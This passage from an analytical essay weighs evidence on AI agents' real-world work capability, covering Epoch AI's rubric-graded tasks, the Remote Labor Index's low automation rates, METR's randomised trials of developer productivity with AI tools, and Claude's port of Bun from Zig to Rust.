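The 17-point difference is based on few tasks. If Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average lead over 11 tasks, as in October, would have a standard error of about 9 points. A 17-point lead would then be just under two standard errors. With a standard deviation of 15 points, it would be nearly four. With a single attempt per task, some of the variation may be luck.

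The finding that no model met the standard on any task sounds worse than the average scores because missing one item is enough to fail a task. If a rubric had ten items and a model met each one independently 82% of the time, it would meet all ten in only $0.82^{10} \approx 14\%$ of tasks, and it would fail all of 11 such tasks about one time in five. But the items aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues suspect that models mostly meet the easier ones. If so, a model could stay at 82% for a long time, or it could reach 100% on several tasks at once by learning to do the one thing it was missing.

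Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task from the collection because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks is a sensible way to find out what models still can't do, but it means that a result of zero partly reflects which tasks were chosen. If that task had stayed in, at least one model would probably have met the standard on at least one task.

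People might not always reach 100% on their first attempt either. Employees revise drafts with each other, and METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches in their blind review. If Epoch AI mixed first drafts by its staff with the models' work and graded them without knowing which was which, it would learn how far below a normal employee the models are. The comparison would matter most for Fable 5.2, because its 18-point shortfall could be large or small depending on how people score.

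All the tasks also come from one employer, Epoch AI, which researches AI and wrote the rubrics for its own work. An accounting firm or a travel agency might have more of the clearly defined tasks that the models did best on, or might care about things the rubrics leave out.

### Paid projects from many clients

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of clients. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects, most of them from freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. Each project includes the client's original brief and the work a paid freelancer delivered. An agent gets the brief, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the main score, the automation rate, as the share of projects in which evaluators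 judge the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

The first scores were close to zero. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported that the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects (about six) and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8% (about two). GPT-5 did so on 1.7% (four projects), although it scored 90.6% on WebVoyager and 57.7% on Online-Mind2Web.

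Manus also did better on cheap projects than on expensive ones. Scale AI puts Manus's earnings at $1,720, or nearly $290 per successful project, while the average project in the collection was worth almost $600. The whole collection was worth more than $140,000, so Manus completed only about 1.2% of the work by value.

Strict evaluators can't explain scores this low. If they would have accepted a second competent freelancer's work only 68% of the time, the rate at which METR's maintainers accepted human patches, adjusting for that would raise Manus's score from 2.5% to just 3.7%. The faults were also more basic than differences in taste. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failed submissions were below a professional standard, 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, for example with cut-off videos or empty folders, and 17.6% had technical problems.

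Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, who contributed to the index, said in HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* that scores were still below 5% after six months. The Center for AI Safety has since reported that the newest models automate substantially more of the projects than their predecessors. The first results are therefore a poor guide to current agents.

The index's low scores were not much use for ranking agents, because there were so few successes to compare. A score of 2.5% on 240 projects has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so the order of Manus, GPT-5 and Gemini could easily have been different with another set of projects. As scores rise, the index should rank agents more reliably. It still won't cover all remote work, because it leaves out jobs that require dealing directly with the client, such as tutoring.

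### METR's trial of experienced developers

Flawed work adds nothing to an automation rate, and a rubric score doesn't measure how long the flaws would take to fix. A draft that meets 82% of the requirements could save an employee most of a day, or take more time to fix than it saves. METR's randomised trial directly measured how AI tools affected the time programmers took to finish their work.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real issues that they would have worked on anyway, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.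 The developers recorded their screens and reported their working time.

The table shows the results for an issue that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

AI made the developers slower, but after the trial they believed it had made them faster. The 95% confidence interval for the measured time is 102 to 139 minutes, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no slowdown to a large one. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading and correcting what it wrote.

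The trial's result is compatible with the high benchmark scores of the same period because the two measured different things. The benchmarks tested agents working alone and judged them only by tests, while the trial tested people who already knew the code very well and had to meet the project's full standard for documentation and style. A developer new to the project would have been slower without AI and might have gained more from it.

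METR began a larger trial in August 2025, and its early results point the other way. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest that newer models speed developers up materially. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) estimates that developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither interval rules out that AI made no difference.

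METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because developers kept some of their work out of the trial. Each issue in the trial had an even chance of being assigned to the group without AI, and many developers no longer wanted to do certain jobs without it. Some declined to take part at all. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who was willing to join.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten issues that would each take an hour without AI. AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the other five, saving 25% overall. If the developer holds back four of the five issues on which AI helps, the trial includes only six issues, and AI saves half an hour out of six hours, or about 8%. Random assignment still gives a fair estimate for those six issues, but not for all ten.

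Developers who run several agents at once cause a different problem, because the time recorded per issue can hide a gain from AI. Suppose a developer uses AI to work on two issues during the same hour and records an hour for each. If each issue would also have taken an hour without AI, the records show no gain, even though the developer finished twice as much work in that hour.

The argument that the estimate is too low depends partly on developers' expectations, which the first trial gives reason to doubt. Its participants expected AI to save 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it. Developers in the second trial held back the work on which they expected AI to help most, so nobody measured whether it would have. A real speed-up is likely, given the better models and the direction of the new results, but its size is unclear. METR is now exploring other methods, such as estimating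 the time saved from records of developers' sessions with coding agents.

### The Bun port

Agents have also completed work on a scale that none of these studies tested. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude ported it to another language, Rust, in 11 days under the supervision of one engineer.

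One engineer can't have checked that much code closely. At 500 lines an hour, just reading the original would take more than 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The supervisor could direct the agents and look into problems, but most of the checking had to be automatic.

Bun was unusually well suited to this. It already had a large test suite, mostly in JavaScript and TypeScript, that runs the finished program and checks what it does, so the same tests work on both the Zig and Rust versions. Agents on SWE-bench never see the tests, but agents working on a port can run them repeatedly and fix whatever fails. Where the tests don't cover something, agents can check the old program's behavior to see what the new one should do.

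Epoch AI's tasks had none of these advantages. The models had one attempt, no feedback, and no existing program to show which experiment was worth running or which finding belonged in the headline. The port fits Epoch AI's finding that models do best on clearly defined tasks, and shows how large such a task can be. It also shows that a low score from a single unaided attempt can understate what agents achieve with a supervisor and good tests.

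But the port is a single success, and people are more likely to write about a rewrite that worked than about one they abandoned. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also owns Bun. To estimate how often such ports succeed, someone would have to list planned ports before the work began and count how many of them the maintainers were still using a year later.
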